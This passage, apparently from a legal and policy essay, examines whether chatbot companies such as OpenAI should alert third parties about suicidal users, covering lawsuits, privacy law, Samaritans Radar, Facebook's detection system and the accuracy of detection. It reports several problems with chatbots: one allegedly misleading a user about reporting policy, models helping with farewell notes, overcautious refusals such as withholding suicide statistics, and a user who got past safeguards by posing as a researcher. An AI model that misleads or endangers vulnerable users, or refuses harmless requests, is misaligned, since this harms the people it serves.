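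In August 2025 a Connecticut man who had confided in ChatGPT killed his mother and then himself, and both estates have sued OpenAI. The company asked Judge Richard Seeborg to halt the federal case in favor of the one in San Francisco. He refused, partly because what a company knew about the risk of self-harm may differ from what it knew about the risk of harm to others, the Daily Journal reported. A jury could therefore find that OpenAI should have foreseen one of the deaths but not the other.

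### Section 230 and free speech

Technology companies usually have two further defenses, and neither fits a failure to alert someone very well. One is Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. It probably doesn't cover ChatGPT's replies, because OpenAI's own system generates them. The user's messages are somebody else's words, but a family suing because the company alerted no one isn't trying to hold it responsible for publishing them. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to let a woman sue a modeling website that had allegedly failed to warn her about two men who found their victims through it.

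The leading test of the free-speech defense is the Florida mother's suit against Character.AI. According to a George Mason University presentation that reproduces part of its brief, the company compared its chatbot's output to music, films and video games and argued that she had identified no legal duty. Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that the Constitution barred the suit (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). The parties later settled, so no court decided the merits. A legal commentary on Mondaq concluded early in 2026 that American courts had not adopted any general duty for chatbot companies. Free speech is even less relevant when a family complains that the company phoned nobody, since the family isn't asking the court to punish anything the chatbot wrote.

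### When a promised alert fails

Suppose the woman has named her sister under Trusted Contact. On the night she writes that she has chosen a day, ChatGPT warns her that OpenAI may notify her sister, but the reviewers are overwhelmed and nobody opens the case until morning, after she has died. If OpenAI had never offered the feature, the sister would have had to show that the company had a special relationship with the woman, or blame ChatGPT's replies. Because OpenAI did offer it, she can argue that the company undertook to help and did so carelessly.

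The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, makes someone who undertakes to protect another person liable for carelessness if it increased the risk or if the harm came about because someone relied on the help. If the sister used to phone every evening and stopped because she expected an alert, there is a good argument for liability. If the sister did nothing differently, the failed alert left the woman no worse off than she would have been without the feature, so the claim is much weaker.

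OpenAI has worded its promises to limit such reliance. It calls the one-hour review a goal, tells users that the feature is not an emergency service and says only that it "may" notify the contact. This wording should protect it from liability for an occasional late review. It would probably help less if the system had been broken for weeks and the company knew. A reviewer's error in reading a case and mistaking it for fiction falls somewhere between these two failures. The *Tarasoff* court held that a mistake obvious only in hindsight doesn't prove negligence, and the same standard would suit trained reviewers.

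A chatbot can also make promises that its company never approved. Joshua Enneking appears to be the 26-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT in August 2025 that his preparations for suicide were complete. His mother alleges that ChatGPT had earlier told him OpenAI rarely reported users to the authorities, and usually only for imminent plans with specific details. He then gave the details. OpenAI's stated policy that month was not to refer self-harm cases to the police. If the allegation is true, he may have died believing that someone had been given the chance to stop him, and the company's published disclaimers would be a poor answer to his mother's complaint.

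A state can also act against a company that breaks its promises. To show that OpenAI had misled parents, an attorney general could start with the alerts that the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers never received. Section 230 may not shield the company from such a claim. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the family of a teenager who had died by suicide sued an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban bullies and allegedly never did. A federal appeals court dismissed the family's product liability claims but let them sue over the promise.

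Companies might decide it is safer to promise nothing, a real danger but one that is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI already faced at least a dozen coordinated suits when it launched Trusted Contact in May 2026, so its lawyers evidently thought the risk worth taking. Once one company has shown that alerts are feasible, competitors without them also become easier to criticize. California generally keeps juries from treating a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, but its courts don't apply that rule to strict product liability. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families may be able to use Trusted Contact as evidence that OpenAI could have offered alerts sooner.

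Legislators could reduce companies' incentive to do nothing. Many states bar lawsuits against first-aid volunteers over ordinary mistakes, and a similar law could protect a company whose trained reviewer made an honest misjudgment. It should not cover a company that advertises an alert and then fails to staff it.

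## The case against alerting third parties

Some critics, including privacy lawyers and people who have lived with mental illness, argue that a chatbot company should tell nobody about a user's suicidal thoughts, or at least nobody the user hasn't chosen. They developed much of their case against two earlier systems, one for Twitter and one on Facebook, which monitored posts and alerted someone else when a post looked worrying.

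Opponents first object to the disclosure itself. Many people never tell anyone that they have thought of suicide, and an alert can't be taken back. If the woman in the invented conversation has a violent husband and the alert reaches him, he can use it to keep her at home or to argue that she is unfit to look after their children. If she was typing on a computer her employer monitors, her manager may learn of it too.

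The second complaint is that a company's software has to check everyone's conversations to find the few that suggest danger. Staff then read some of them, even if no alert ever goes out. NDTV, reporting on the launch of Trusted Contact, described ChatGPT as "a judgment-free, 24/7 confessional" for many of its users. People who treat it that way don't expect staff to read their conversations.

### Samaritans Radar

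On October 29, 2014, the British helpline charity Samaritans launched Radar, a free tool for Twitter users who worried about missing a friend's cry for help. Radar searched the public posts of the people a subscriber followed for words and phrases that suggested distress. If it found any, it emailed the subscriber a link to the post, with advice on offering support. According to Samaritans, nobody notified the people whose posts Radar monitored or asked for their consent.

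The legal scholar Paul Bernal pointed out on the media law blog Inforrm (2014) that only the person who installed Radar had agreed to anything, and that "we don't generally have control over who follows us". The charity answered that people could make their accounts private, but that would have cut them off from the public conversations where many of them found support.

People with experience of mental illness were the first to protest, according to TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users*, and they soon brought in lawyers and other experts. They warned that bullies could sign up as easily as friends, and that people who were struggling would start to censor themselves. *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), a post on the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs, said the main issue was "the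 threat many vulnerable people feel from the presence of the app". Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologized a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015.

The charity had defended the tool on its website by saying that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, disagreed. In a December 2014 letter, which Information Rights and Wrongs obtained and published the next year, it concluded that Radar had very likely handled information about people's mental health. It also thought readers would see a post differently if it came with a warning from a respected suicide charity. The charity had tested Radar mostly on people connected to the project, and press reports suggested that only 4% of its alerts were genuine. The regulator judged that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely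 to have complied with the law.

Radar relied on the consent of the person receiving the alerts, when it needed the consent of the person they were about. A sister's wish to receive alerts about a woman can't replace the woman's own agreement, and someone who posts in public hasn't agreed that a charity may tell her colleagues she could be suicidal. Trusted Contact avoids this mistake because the user chooses who may be alerted. A chatbot user who hasn't chosen anyone has a stronger reason to object than Radar's critics had, because she wasn't writing for an audience. The episode is weaker evidence that the alerts caused harm. The regulator knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered damage or distress while Radar was running, so the protest was mostly about what it might do.

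### Facebook's detection system

Facebook began testing software in the United States in March 2017 to find posts by people who might be suicidal, and that November it extended the system to other countries. The software looked for patterns in posts, live videos and the comments on them, where a friend asking "Are you ok?" could be a strong sign. Trained staff reviewed what it found and could send the person information about support or contact the local emergency services. Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reported that more than 100 welfare checks in one month followed concerns raised by the software. Users didn't have to name a contact, and Facebook didn't ask each of them beforehand whether they wanted this.

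Paul Scates, a mental health campaigner, told VICE News that the tool was "hugely dangerous with potentially disastrous outcomes". He asked who would make sure people got suitable support afterwards.

Facebook left out the European Union. Rosen, one of its vice presidents, cited "sensitivities" but declined to discuss them with reporters, according to Fortune (2017). Ashley Winton, a lawyer whom VICE News consulted, attributed the decision to European law, which protects health information strictly. Software that classifies a person as depressed would need that person's explicit consent, so Facebook would have had to seek consent from its roughly 250 million EU users.

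Later events largely supported Winton. In early 2019 Facebook told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it wanted to bring the system to Europe and pass the details of people at risk to police and voluntary organizations. The commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) says that Facebook relied on a public interest exception instead of proposing to ask for consent. It also says that the commission questioned the legal basis and the safeguards, and suggested that Facebook first consult public health authorities. Helen Dixon, who led the commission, said in The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* that Facebook had accepted this view and agreed to do more work.

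In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the software only to find and remove posts that broke its rules, and the regulator had no significant concerns about that. So Facebook could scan Europeans' posts for signs of suicide in order to remove posts, but it had not shown that it could lawfully use the results to send someone to the author's home. This suggests that a chatbot company can more easily justify scanning a conversation to improve the reply than to alert a third party.

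The restriction may have done harm. Mosseri (2020), in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, wrote that software had found more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organizations and emergency services in the United States that autumn. Under the restriction, Europeans in similar danger had to depend on somebody else reporting their posts. The figure doesn't show whether the referrals helped anyone, and it comes from a company that was asking regulators for permission. In April 2022, after talks with the British health department and the data protection regulator, the company began sending posts that its software found in the UK, but still not those in the EU, to human reviewers who could call the emergency services.

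### What American law allows

The main federal limit on alerts is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from knowingly revealing the contents to "any person or entity" unless an exception applies (18 U.S.C. § 2702).

Section 2702(b)(3) allows a company to disclose a message with the lawful consent of the person who wrote it. Section 2702(b)(8) allows a company to disclose relevant messages to "a governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the emergency requires disclosure without delay. Governmental entities include the police but not a sister, a friend or a private helpline.

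A short alert may still violate the ban. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that the "contents" of a message include any information about its substance or meaning. OpenAI's sample alert includes no transcript, but it tells the contact that the user discussed suicide, which is information about the substance of the user's messages. Section 2702(c)(6) lets a company give private people other records about a customer, such as the fact that she has an account. That exception might cover a text that said only "please call your sister tonight", but a judge could well decide that the text still conveyed what she had written.

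It is uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn thinks it does. She writes that for more than twenty years, courts have treated what people send to a website as electronic communication, even though a computer, not a person, receives it. She also found that a federal agent had cited the Act when applying for a warrant for a user's records from OpenAI, though she concedes he may have copied the wording from a template. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) tentatively supports the same view but states that no known reported decision had squarely settled whether the Act protects a conversation with a chatbot.

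The first of two arguments against coverage by the Stored Communications Act is that a person who writes to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI, which makes the company a party to the conversation, not its carrier. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* explains that the law doesn't apply to the government's access to records held by a party to a communication. Section 2702(b)(3) also allows disclosure with the consent of a message's addressee, so OpenAI, if it is the addressee, could in effect give itself permission.

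The second comes from *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a dispute over evidence for a murder trial. The California Court of Appeal ruled that the Act doesn't cover Snap and Meta because they use their customers' content for their own business purposes. OpenAI uses conversations to improve its models, so the same reasoning might exempt it too. The case went to the California Supreme Court, where the digital rights group EFF argued that people have "a reasonable expectation of privacy" even when a company can read what they store with it. EFF warned that the lower court's reasoning would let companies choose to disclose messages to any other private party. That might suit a company that wants to text a user's relatives, but companies with worse motives would have the same freedom.

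Until a court decides, a careful lawyer would advise a chatbot company to assume that the Act applies. If a family sues OpenAI for not calling them, the company can answer that federal law forbade it to reveal what an adult user had written. That defense is much weaker against a claim that OpenAI should have called the police. A state would also find it hard to copy China's rule, because it can't require a disclosure that a federal statute prohibits.

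Clinicians have more freedom to alert others. HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, lets them disclose a patient's information if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. Under 45 CFR 164.512(j), they may tell anyone reasonably able to help. HIPAA doesn't require them to do so, and state law or professional rules may be stricter. HIPAA covers insurers, most health care providers and the firms that handle records for them. It doesn't normally cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public, so the company has no duties under HIPAA but can't rely on its exception either. A therapist may therefore be free to phone the woman's sister when OpenAI is not.

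States add their own rules. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects health information that HIPAA doesn't cover, and Hanson writes that this includes what software infers about a person's mental state. Section 19.373.030 of the state's code requires a company to get the user's consent before collecting such data, unless the company needs it to provide a service the user requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent, with the same exception. The statute doesn't appear to have a general exception for saving a life. Washington's chatbot law will soon require companies to make the kind of inference that its privacy law restricts. Hanson wants lawmakers to create clear protections for companies whose duties under the two laws conflict.

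### What European law allows

Article 4(15) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts information about a person's mental health as health data. Article 9(1) bans companies from using health data unless an exception applies, and three exceptions could cover an alert.

Article 9(2)(a) allows the use of health data with explicit consent. The person has to agree to a stated purpose, so a line in the terms of service is not enough, and Article 7(3) lets her withdraw consent at any time. Article 9(2)(c) allows their use to protect someone's vital interests, which essentially means her life, but only if she is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Article 9(2)(g) allows their use for reasons of substantial public interest if EU or national law provides the basis. A company can't decide for itself that suicide prevention is in the public interest, which was a difficulty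 with Facebook's plan.

The exception for vital interests is narrow. A woman typing to a chatbot is physically able to answer a question, and many suicidal people are legally capable of making decisions. If she writes that she has chosen a day next week, the exception probably doesn't apply, because the company could ask for her consent. It probably does apply if she writes that she has taken an overdose and then stops replying, but by then the company may have very little time to act.

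Companies have reason to be cautious because Article 83(5) allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

### Texting the sister

Suppose the woman writes on a Tuesday night that she will kill herself on Friday, and the company wants to text her sister. In the first version, she named her sister in March and ticked a box agreeing to an alert. In the second, she has never named anyone, but the company has her sister's number because she once pasted it into a conversation.

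| What the company does | Stored Communications Act, if it applies | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the sister with prior consent | Allowed by § 2702(b)(3) | Allowed by Article 9(2)(a) if the consent was explicit and she hasn't withdrawn it |
| Texts the sister without consent | No clear exception | Allowed by Article 9(2)(c) only if the woman can't consent; otherwise the company needs a basis in law, such as Article 9(2)(g) |
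| Calls the police without consent | Allowed by § 2702(b)(8) in an emergency | The same conditions as for texting the sister |

With her consent, the text is lawful in both places as long as the company keeps to what she agreed to. If she agreed that her sister would learn only the general reason, the company can't attach the conversation. If she removes her sister as a contact while a reviewer is still reading, the company should stop, because it no longer has her permission.

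If the woman hasn't consented, American law lets the company call the police, who may come to her door, but doesn't let it discreetly text her sister. The lawful way to reach the sister might be to tell the police and hope that they phone her. This makes little sense as a way to protect privacy. Congress wrote the emergency exception for companies that carried messages between people, and probably wasn't thinking of a company that wanted to tell a relative about a customer's despair.

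In both places, the company's better option is to have the chatbot ask the woman whether it can text her sister. If she agrees, her answer can count as consent under the American statute and, if the question is clear and she is free to refuse, under the GDPR. She would be deciding in the middle of a crisis, and she may say no, but with three days until Friday there is time to ask more than once.

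### How far consent answers the critics

The case against alerting third parties is much weaker when the user has agreed in advance. Neither Radar nor Facebook asked for consent from the people they monitored, and consent greatly reduces the most serious legal problems on both sides of the Atlantic. Critics who object to Trusted Contact on the same grounds as they object to Radar have to explain why an adult shouldn't be free to let someone she has chosen know that she may be in crisis.

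Even a brief alert, which supporters say reveals little, discloses the woman's suicidal thoughts. It leaves out the affair or the debt she may have mentioned, but the suicidal thoughts may be what she most wanted to hide. The British regulator's point about Radar also applies, because a message carries extra weight when it comes from an organization that seems to know. A frightened sister may pay little attention to OpenAI's caution that the alert could be mistaken.

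The third reply is that life matters more than privacy. This argument is strongest for a rare exception when death seems imminent, and it doesn't justify routine alerts without consent. If the company knew that the woman would die on Friday and that her sister could prevent it, few people would want it to keep quiet even if section 2702 prohibited disclosure, and it would deserve some sympathy from a judge. But a company never knows this much when it decides. It has to adopt a rule for everyone whose messages look similar, and most of the people it exposed might have lived anyway. If some users also stop confiding because they fear exposure, alerts could put lives at risk.

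Several objections remain even when the user has agreed to alerts. One is that she may not have agreed freely. A controlling husband could stand over her while she enters his name as her trusted contact, and OpenAI would see only an ordinary invitation and acceptance. She couldn't secretly remove him later, because OpenAI notifies contacts who are removed. A company could reduce this danger by letting users switch off alerts without the contact finding out. Some contacts would then wrongly believe that they would still be alerted, but the added protection seems worth it.

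Shared devices are a similar problem. ChatGPT shows its warning in the conversation, where anyone else using the computer may see it. The sister may get her alert at a work address that her employer's technical staff can read, or on a tablet that her children use. The woman agreed to tell one person, but she can't control who else sees that person's screen. It would help if the first message said only that there was an urgent notice about someone the sister had agreed to support, and showed the reason after she confirmed who she was.

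Reviewing conversations for danger also creates a record. Pfefferkorn calls chatbot logs a "treasure trove for law enforcement", and labels marking conversations as suicidal would make them easier to search. She worries about warrants that ask a company for every account that entered a certain prompt, instead of naming a suspect. Opponents in a lawsuit can obtain conversations too. Colorado Lawyer explains that even if the Act stops OpenAI from answering a civil subpoena, a court can order a party to hand over her own chats, so the woman's husband might obtain them in a custody dispute. Deleting the chats may not prevent this. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. A provider that reviews conversations for danger could at least delete its labels and reviewers' notes after a short, published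 period.

The objection to scanning also holds, although it isn't really an objection to alerts. Millions of users never turned on Trusted Contact, but software still scans their conversations for signs of suicide, and another user's consent can't cover them. Abolishing alerts wouldn't change this, because a company needs the same kind of software to show a helpline number, which a growing number of states require. Someone who objects to any scanning has to oppose automatic crisis referral too, and few critics of alerts go that far. It is more reasonable to insist that staff read as few conversations as possible, and that a company that reads them to protect users doesn't use them for anything else.

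## How well companies can tell who is in danger

A helpline banner and an alert to a sister both depend on software that picks out the right conversations. How hard that is depends on what the company wants to know. Chatbots have become good at recognizing plain statements, such as when the woman in the invented conversation writes that she has chosen a day. They are still uneven with indirect signs, such as when she writes that she has become a burden to her family but doesn't mention death. To know whether she will try to kill herself on Friday, the company would have to predict an attempt, which nobody can do reliably, including clinicians who have met the patient.

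### Plain statements

Companies report high scores on their own tests. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single, invented messages that showed clear risk, such as a request for self-harm methods from someone in crisis. The model refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research.

In October 2025, OpenAI ran tests on harder conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. On more than 1,000 of these about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that the new version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians separately reviewed 630 answers and found 52% fewer undesirable ones from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

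All of these percentages describe the chatbots' replies, not the separate software that triggers Claude's banner or sends a ChatGPT conversation to a reviewer. A chatbot can answer a suicidal user kindly even if that software flags nothing. Neither company appears to have published how many suicidal users its detection software misses or how many users who aren't suicidal it flags, and nobody can judge an alert system without both numbers.

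Independent researchers can test only what a chatbot writes back. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians had earlier rated how risky it would be to answer each one. The researchers asked every question 100 times in each public app and 100 times through each model's API, the interface that other companies use to build their own products. An AI model then classified each of the 30,000 responses as either a direct answer or a refusal or deflection. Its labels matched those of human coders in 289 of 300 cases.

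The apps answered the riskiest questions directly 4.6% of the time, and the APIs 24.8%. For questions one step less risky, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. Some of the caution ChatGPT users see therefore seems to come from safeguards in the app, and a small companion app built on the same model would have to add its own. A direct answer isn't always a bad one, though, since giving the 988 number to a user who asked for advice about suicidal thoughts also counted as direct.

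Some of the same researchers had earlier tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots responded consistently to very risky and very safe questions but not to those in between, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. Saltz and Leibowicz note that Gemini was so cautious that it wouldn't give the number of suicides in the United States each year. Smaller products can be too lax. In one of the 11 studies reviewed in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), 48% of the commercial chatbot apps tested never directed a suicidal user to emergency services.

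### Indirect signs

Hanson describes a "critical gap" between how chatbots handle explicit statements and how they handle passive suicidal thoughts. Her example of the user who had been wondering about death lately comes from *Evaluating LLMs for Suicide Risk Detection*, a small pilot study by the psychologist Yesim Keskin. Keskin gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 60 statements of one or two sentences, drawn from clinical training materials. Twenty expressed ordinary distress, 20 suicidal thoughts without a plan, and 20 imminent risk. She entered each statement in a new chat and coded the content of the reply.

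Gemini consistently offered crisis resources when the risk was imminent. It also responded with concern and a crisis line to a user who sometimes wished to go to sleep and not wake up. The only clear miss Keskin describes is its response to the remark about wondering about death. The coding was not independently checked, and the published version, *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026), bases its warning about indirect expressions on the same remark. One miss by one model is too little evidence to show that chatbots generally miss indirect expressions.

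Larger studies support Hanson's point. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) tested eight models on more than 1,200 invented cases in which the speaker only implied suicidal thoughts, and the models often failed to recognize them. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) reported that every model it compared had trouble with indirect or ambiguous signals.

Newer models still have this weakness. The vendor Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each and ran them on six leading models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the danger was subtle or built up slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). A vendor has a commercial reason to find problems, but the nonprofit Transluce found similar problems in August 2026 when it simulated more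 than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the models now rarely encouraged suicide outright, but most were too willing to help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Many urged the user to seek support while helping.

Messages that look harmless on their own can suggest danger when read together. If the woman mentions on Monday that she feels like a burden, and on Thursday asks for help finding a new home for her cat, only someone who remembers Monday's message will worry about the request. In 2025, the child safety nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford tested four leading chatbots and found that they missed such "breadcrumbs" because they treated messages separately. When Common Sense Media (2026) retested Claude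 in March 2026, Claude showed crisis resources when testers signaled a crisis and held firm when they tried to change the subject. This is a real strength, but it helps only after the chatbot has noticed a signal.

Anthropic's own scores also fall when the danger emerges over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of those scenarios, and its predecessor, Opus 4.1, did so in 56%. In another test, the company had each model continue real conversations that an older Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

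OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. In October 2025 it said its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it reported a 50% improvement with its safety summaries, or 39% when the warning signs were spread over separate conversations. It didn't publish the starting score, but a score of 95% can't rise by half, so the 50% improvement must come from harder cases or a different measure. OpenAI also graded the summaries for factual accuracy, and they averaged 4.34 out of 5. That may be good enough to make a chatbot more careful, but it would be a weak basis for contacting a family member. OpenAI doesn't say whether reviewers see the summaries.

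Some people in danger also hide it. The writer Django Ellenhorn has said that when he was suicidal, he got past a chatbot's safeguards by claiming to be a student doing research. Software that caught every such user would also have to flag many students who really are doing research.

But if the woman says she feels like a burden, the chatbot can ask whether she is thinking of killing herself. Her answer may turn an indirect sign into a plain statement, which software handles much better. She may also say no, as Nicole Eisel did when her school counselors questioned her. For this to work, the chatbot has to keep her talking. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of risk.

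### Why suicidal talk doesn't predict an attempt

Psychologists and psychiatrists have tried to predict suicide for decades, usually with far more information than a chatbot company has. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies that followed people over time. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and it hadn't improved in 50 years. Most of the studies tested one risk factor at a time, so Franklin's team hoped that machine learning, which can combine hundreds of factors, would do better.

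*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models built on the records of more than 14 million people. Most had good overall accuracy, but when a model marked someone as likely to die by suicide, it was right at most 1% of the time in most cases. Because suicide is rare, a model can be accurate overall even if it is wrong about nearly everyone it marks. A model that predicted no suicides at all would be right about almost everyone, but it would not identify anyone in danger.

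Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) were less hopeful about machine learning than Franklin's team. Their paper, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, is the most recent large review. It pooled 53 studies and concluded that the algorithms were no better than the old questionnaires. The algorithms identified 45% to 82% of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm, and correctly classified 91% to 95% of the rest as lower risk. Of the people they marked as high risk, 6% to 17% later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm, depending on which outcome was measured and the type of study.

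A short calculation shows where such numbers come from. The likelihood ratio of a test is the share of real cases it flags divided by the share of everyone else it flags. Multiplying the odds that someone is a real case by this ratio gives the odds after a flag:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

Spittal's team found likelihood ratios of roughly 6.5 to 9.9 and used 10 in its examples. About 0.01% of the general population dies by suicide in a year, so at a ratio of 10, about 0.1% of the people an algorithm flags would do so. Among patients whom a hospital has already treated for self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year, and the figure for flagged patients would be 66%. The same algorithm is therefore far more useful where the outcome is common. A chatbot company rarely knows which of its users have been treated for self-harm.

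Shorter periods make prediction harder still, because fewer people die in a day than in a year. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, modeled predictions for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, when the danger is unusually high. Predicting over a year would produce about 77 false alarms for each correct one, and predicting over a single day would produce about 4,600. A company deciding whether to text the woman's sister tonight faces much the same problem as a clinician making the one-day prediction, but it doesn't have the hospital record.

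Recognizing suicidal thoughts is of limited help in predicting who will die by suicide. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment*, by Large and colleagues, cites reviews in which psychiatric patients with suicidal thoughts were only modestly more likely to die by suicide than those without them. Among patients with mood disorders, the difference could have been due to chance. Teismann's team cites a study that followed more than 80,000 people for up to four years. Those who had reported suicidal thoughts nearly every day died by suicide at ten times the rate of those who reported none, but that was still only about 10 in 3,000.

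Missed cases are just as serious. In a combined analysis of 37 studies of psychiatric patients, 44% of those who died by suicide had not been classified as high-risk. Roughly half or more of suicidal people tell nobody, and between 11% and 17% of people who survive an attempt say they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. Some of the people who tell nobody may tell a chatbot, as Sophie Rottenberg did, which is the best reason to think that chat logs could improve on medical records. A message that names a day for the attempt is also stronger evidence than an answer on a questionnaire. *Suicide prediction models* (2020), a review of the critics' arguments, left open the possibility of better tools. But nobody seems to have published a study that follows chatbot users to see whose messages come before an attempt, so for now a company would be guessing who is in danger.

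### What the errors look like among a million users

Finding people who are talking about suicide now is much easier than predicting an attempt, but software will still miss some of them and wrongly flag other people. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the software catches 90% of them, it finds 1,350 and misses 150. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags one of the other 998,500.

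| | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Users correctly flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Users wrongly flagged | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 12% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are in the state the software looks for. A company could advertise either version as highly accurate, since even the worse one correctly clears 99% of the users who show no explicit signs, but about seven of every eight flags from the worse version are wrong. In the earlier formula, the better detector has a likelihood ratio of 900 and the worse one 90. Both are far above the 10 of a typical prediction algorithm, because the detector only has to recognize what someone has written.

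The 90% and the false-alarm rates are assumptions, because the companies publish neither. Some of the people in the "wrongly flagged" row also need help. For example, the woman would be in that row if, on the night she hopes not to wake up, the software mistook that hope for a suicide plan.

Even if the software has flagged only the right people, most of the 1,350 won't attempt suicide soon. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon and colleagues, 2018) examined patients whose risk scores at a mental health visit were in the top 5%. Within 90 days, 5.4% had attempted suicide and 0.26% had died by suicide. If the same rates applied to the 1,350 users, about 73 would attempt suicide within three months and three or four would die. If the attempts were spread evenly, five or six would fall in the first week. The figures for chatbot users could be higher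 or lower, since a person who states a plan to ChatGPT may have little in common with a patient at an American clinic.

Even with the better detector, a company that alerted someone about every flag might send 2,350 alerts to reach half a dozen people who would have made an attempt that week. That ratio is a fair objection to alerts, but not a decisive one, because a person can need company tonight without being about to die. Teismann's team describes a "severity-based" approach in which clinicians respond to the suicidal thoughts and plans a patient has now. They treat a plausible threat to life as reason enough to act, much as a doctor examines a patient with chest pain without first predicting a heart attack.

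That seems the right basis for alerts too. A company has to show that its alert was a reasonable response to what the woman wrote, since it can't claim to have known that she would die. It also has to consider that nearly everyone who writes something similar will survive and have to live with the consequences of any alert.

### What human reviewers add

A person who reads the surrounding conversation can spot many mistakes that software makes. If a message about having chosen a day to die was written for a character in a novel, earlier chapters are probably in the same chat. A human reader can also recognize that someone who writes that another budget meeting will kill him is complaining about his job.

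Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and dismiss 90% of the wrong flags. With the better detector, 1,215 real cases and about 100 mistakes would get through, so 92% of the alerts would be right. With the worse one, 55% would be right. Even under these generous assumptions, the reviewers would wrongly dismiss 135 real cases in addition to the 150 the software missed, so no alert would go out for 285 of the original 1,500 people.

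Reviewers also cost money. If each case takes five minutes, the better detector's 2,350 flags would require about five full-time reviewers per million users. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, which would require almost 4,000 reviewers, or about 19,000 with the worse detector. They would have to cover nights and weekends in dozens of languages. Trusted Contact needs far fewer because OpenAI has to review only flagged users who have named someone. If one user in a hundred had done so and those users were no more likely than others to be flagged, about 40 reviewers might be enough. A law like China's, which covers everyone, would make careful review much more expensive, which may help explain why the final Measures don't require it.

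Review also takes time. OpenAI's one-hour target is ambitious for a difficult judgment, but people can act very quickly after deciding to die. Reviewers who must work fast will also make more mistakes. A company could ease this by reviewing the clearest and most urgent cases first, though it would have to accept that the software will sometimes get the order wrong.

Two reviewers might not reach the same decision. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. That is the closest figure the company has published to a measure of how often reviewers would agree that a user is in danger. If reviewers differed as often over alerts, whether anyone told the woman's sister would sometimes depend on which reviewer was on shift. A company could have two people read each hard case independently, which would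 roughly double the cost of reviewing those cases.

Fiction is harder to judge than the novelist's example suggests. Transluce's simulated users often expressed their own distress through a story, and a reviewer who dismissed all fiction would miss such users. The reviewer can't ask users whether any of a story is about them, but the chatbot can, so it would help if it asked before the case reached the review queue.

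Trained reviewers can't reliably predict who will harm themselves, either. In a combined analysis that Teismann's team cites, clinicians had classed 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk, and about 80% of the patients they classed as high risk didn't harm themselves. Those clinicians had treated the patients in a hospital, while a company's reviewer has only a transcript. Companies should ask reviewers only to correct misreadings of the text.

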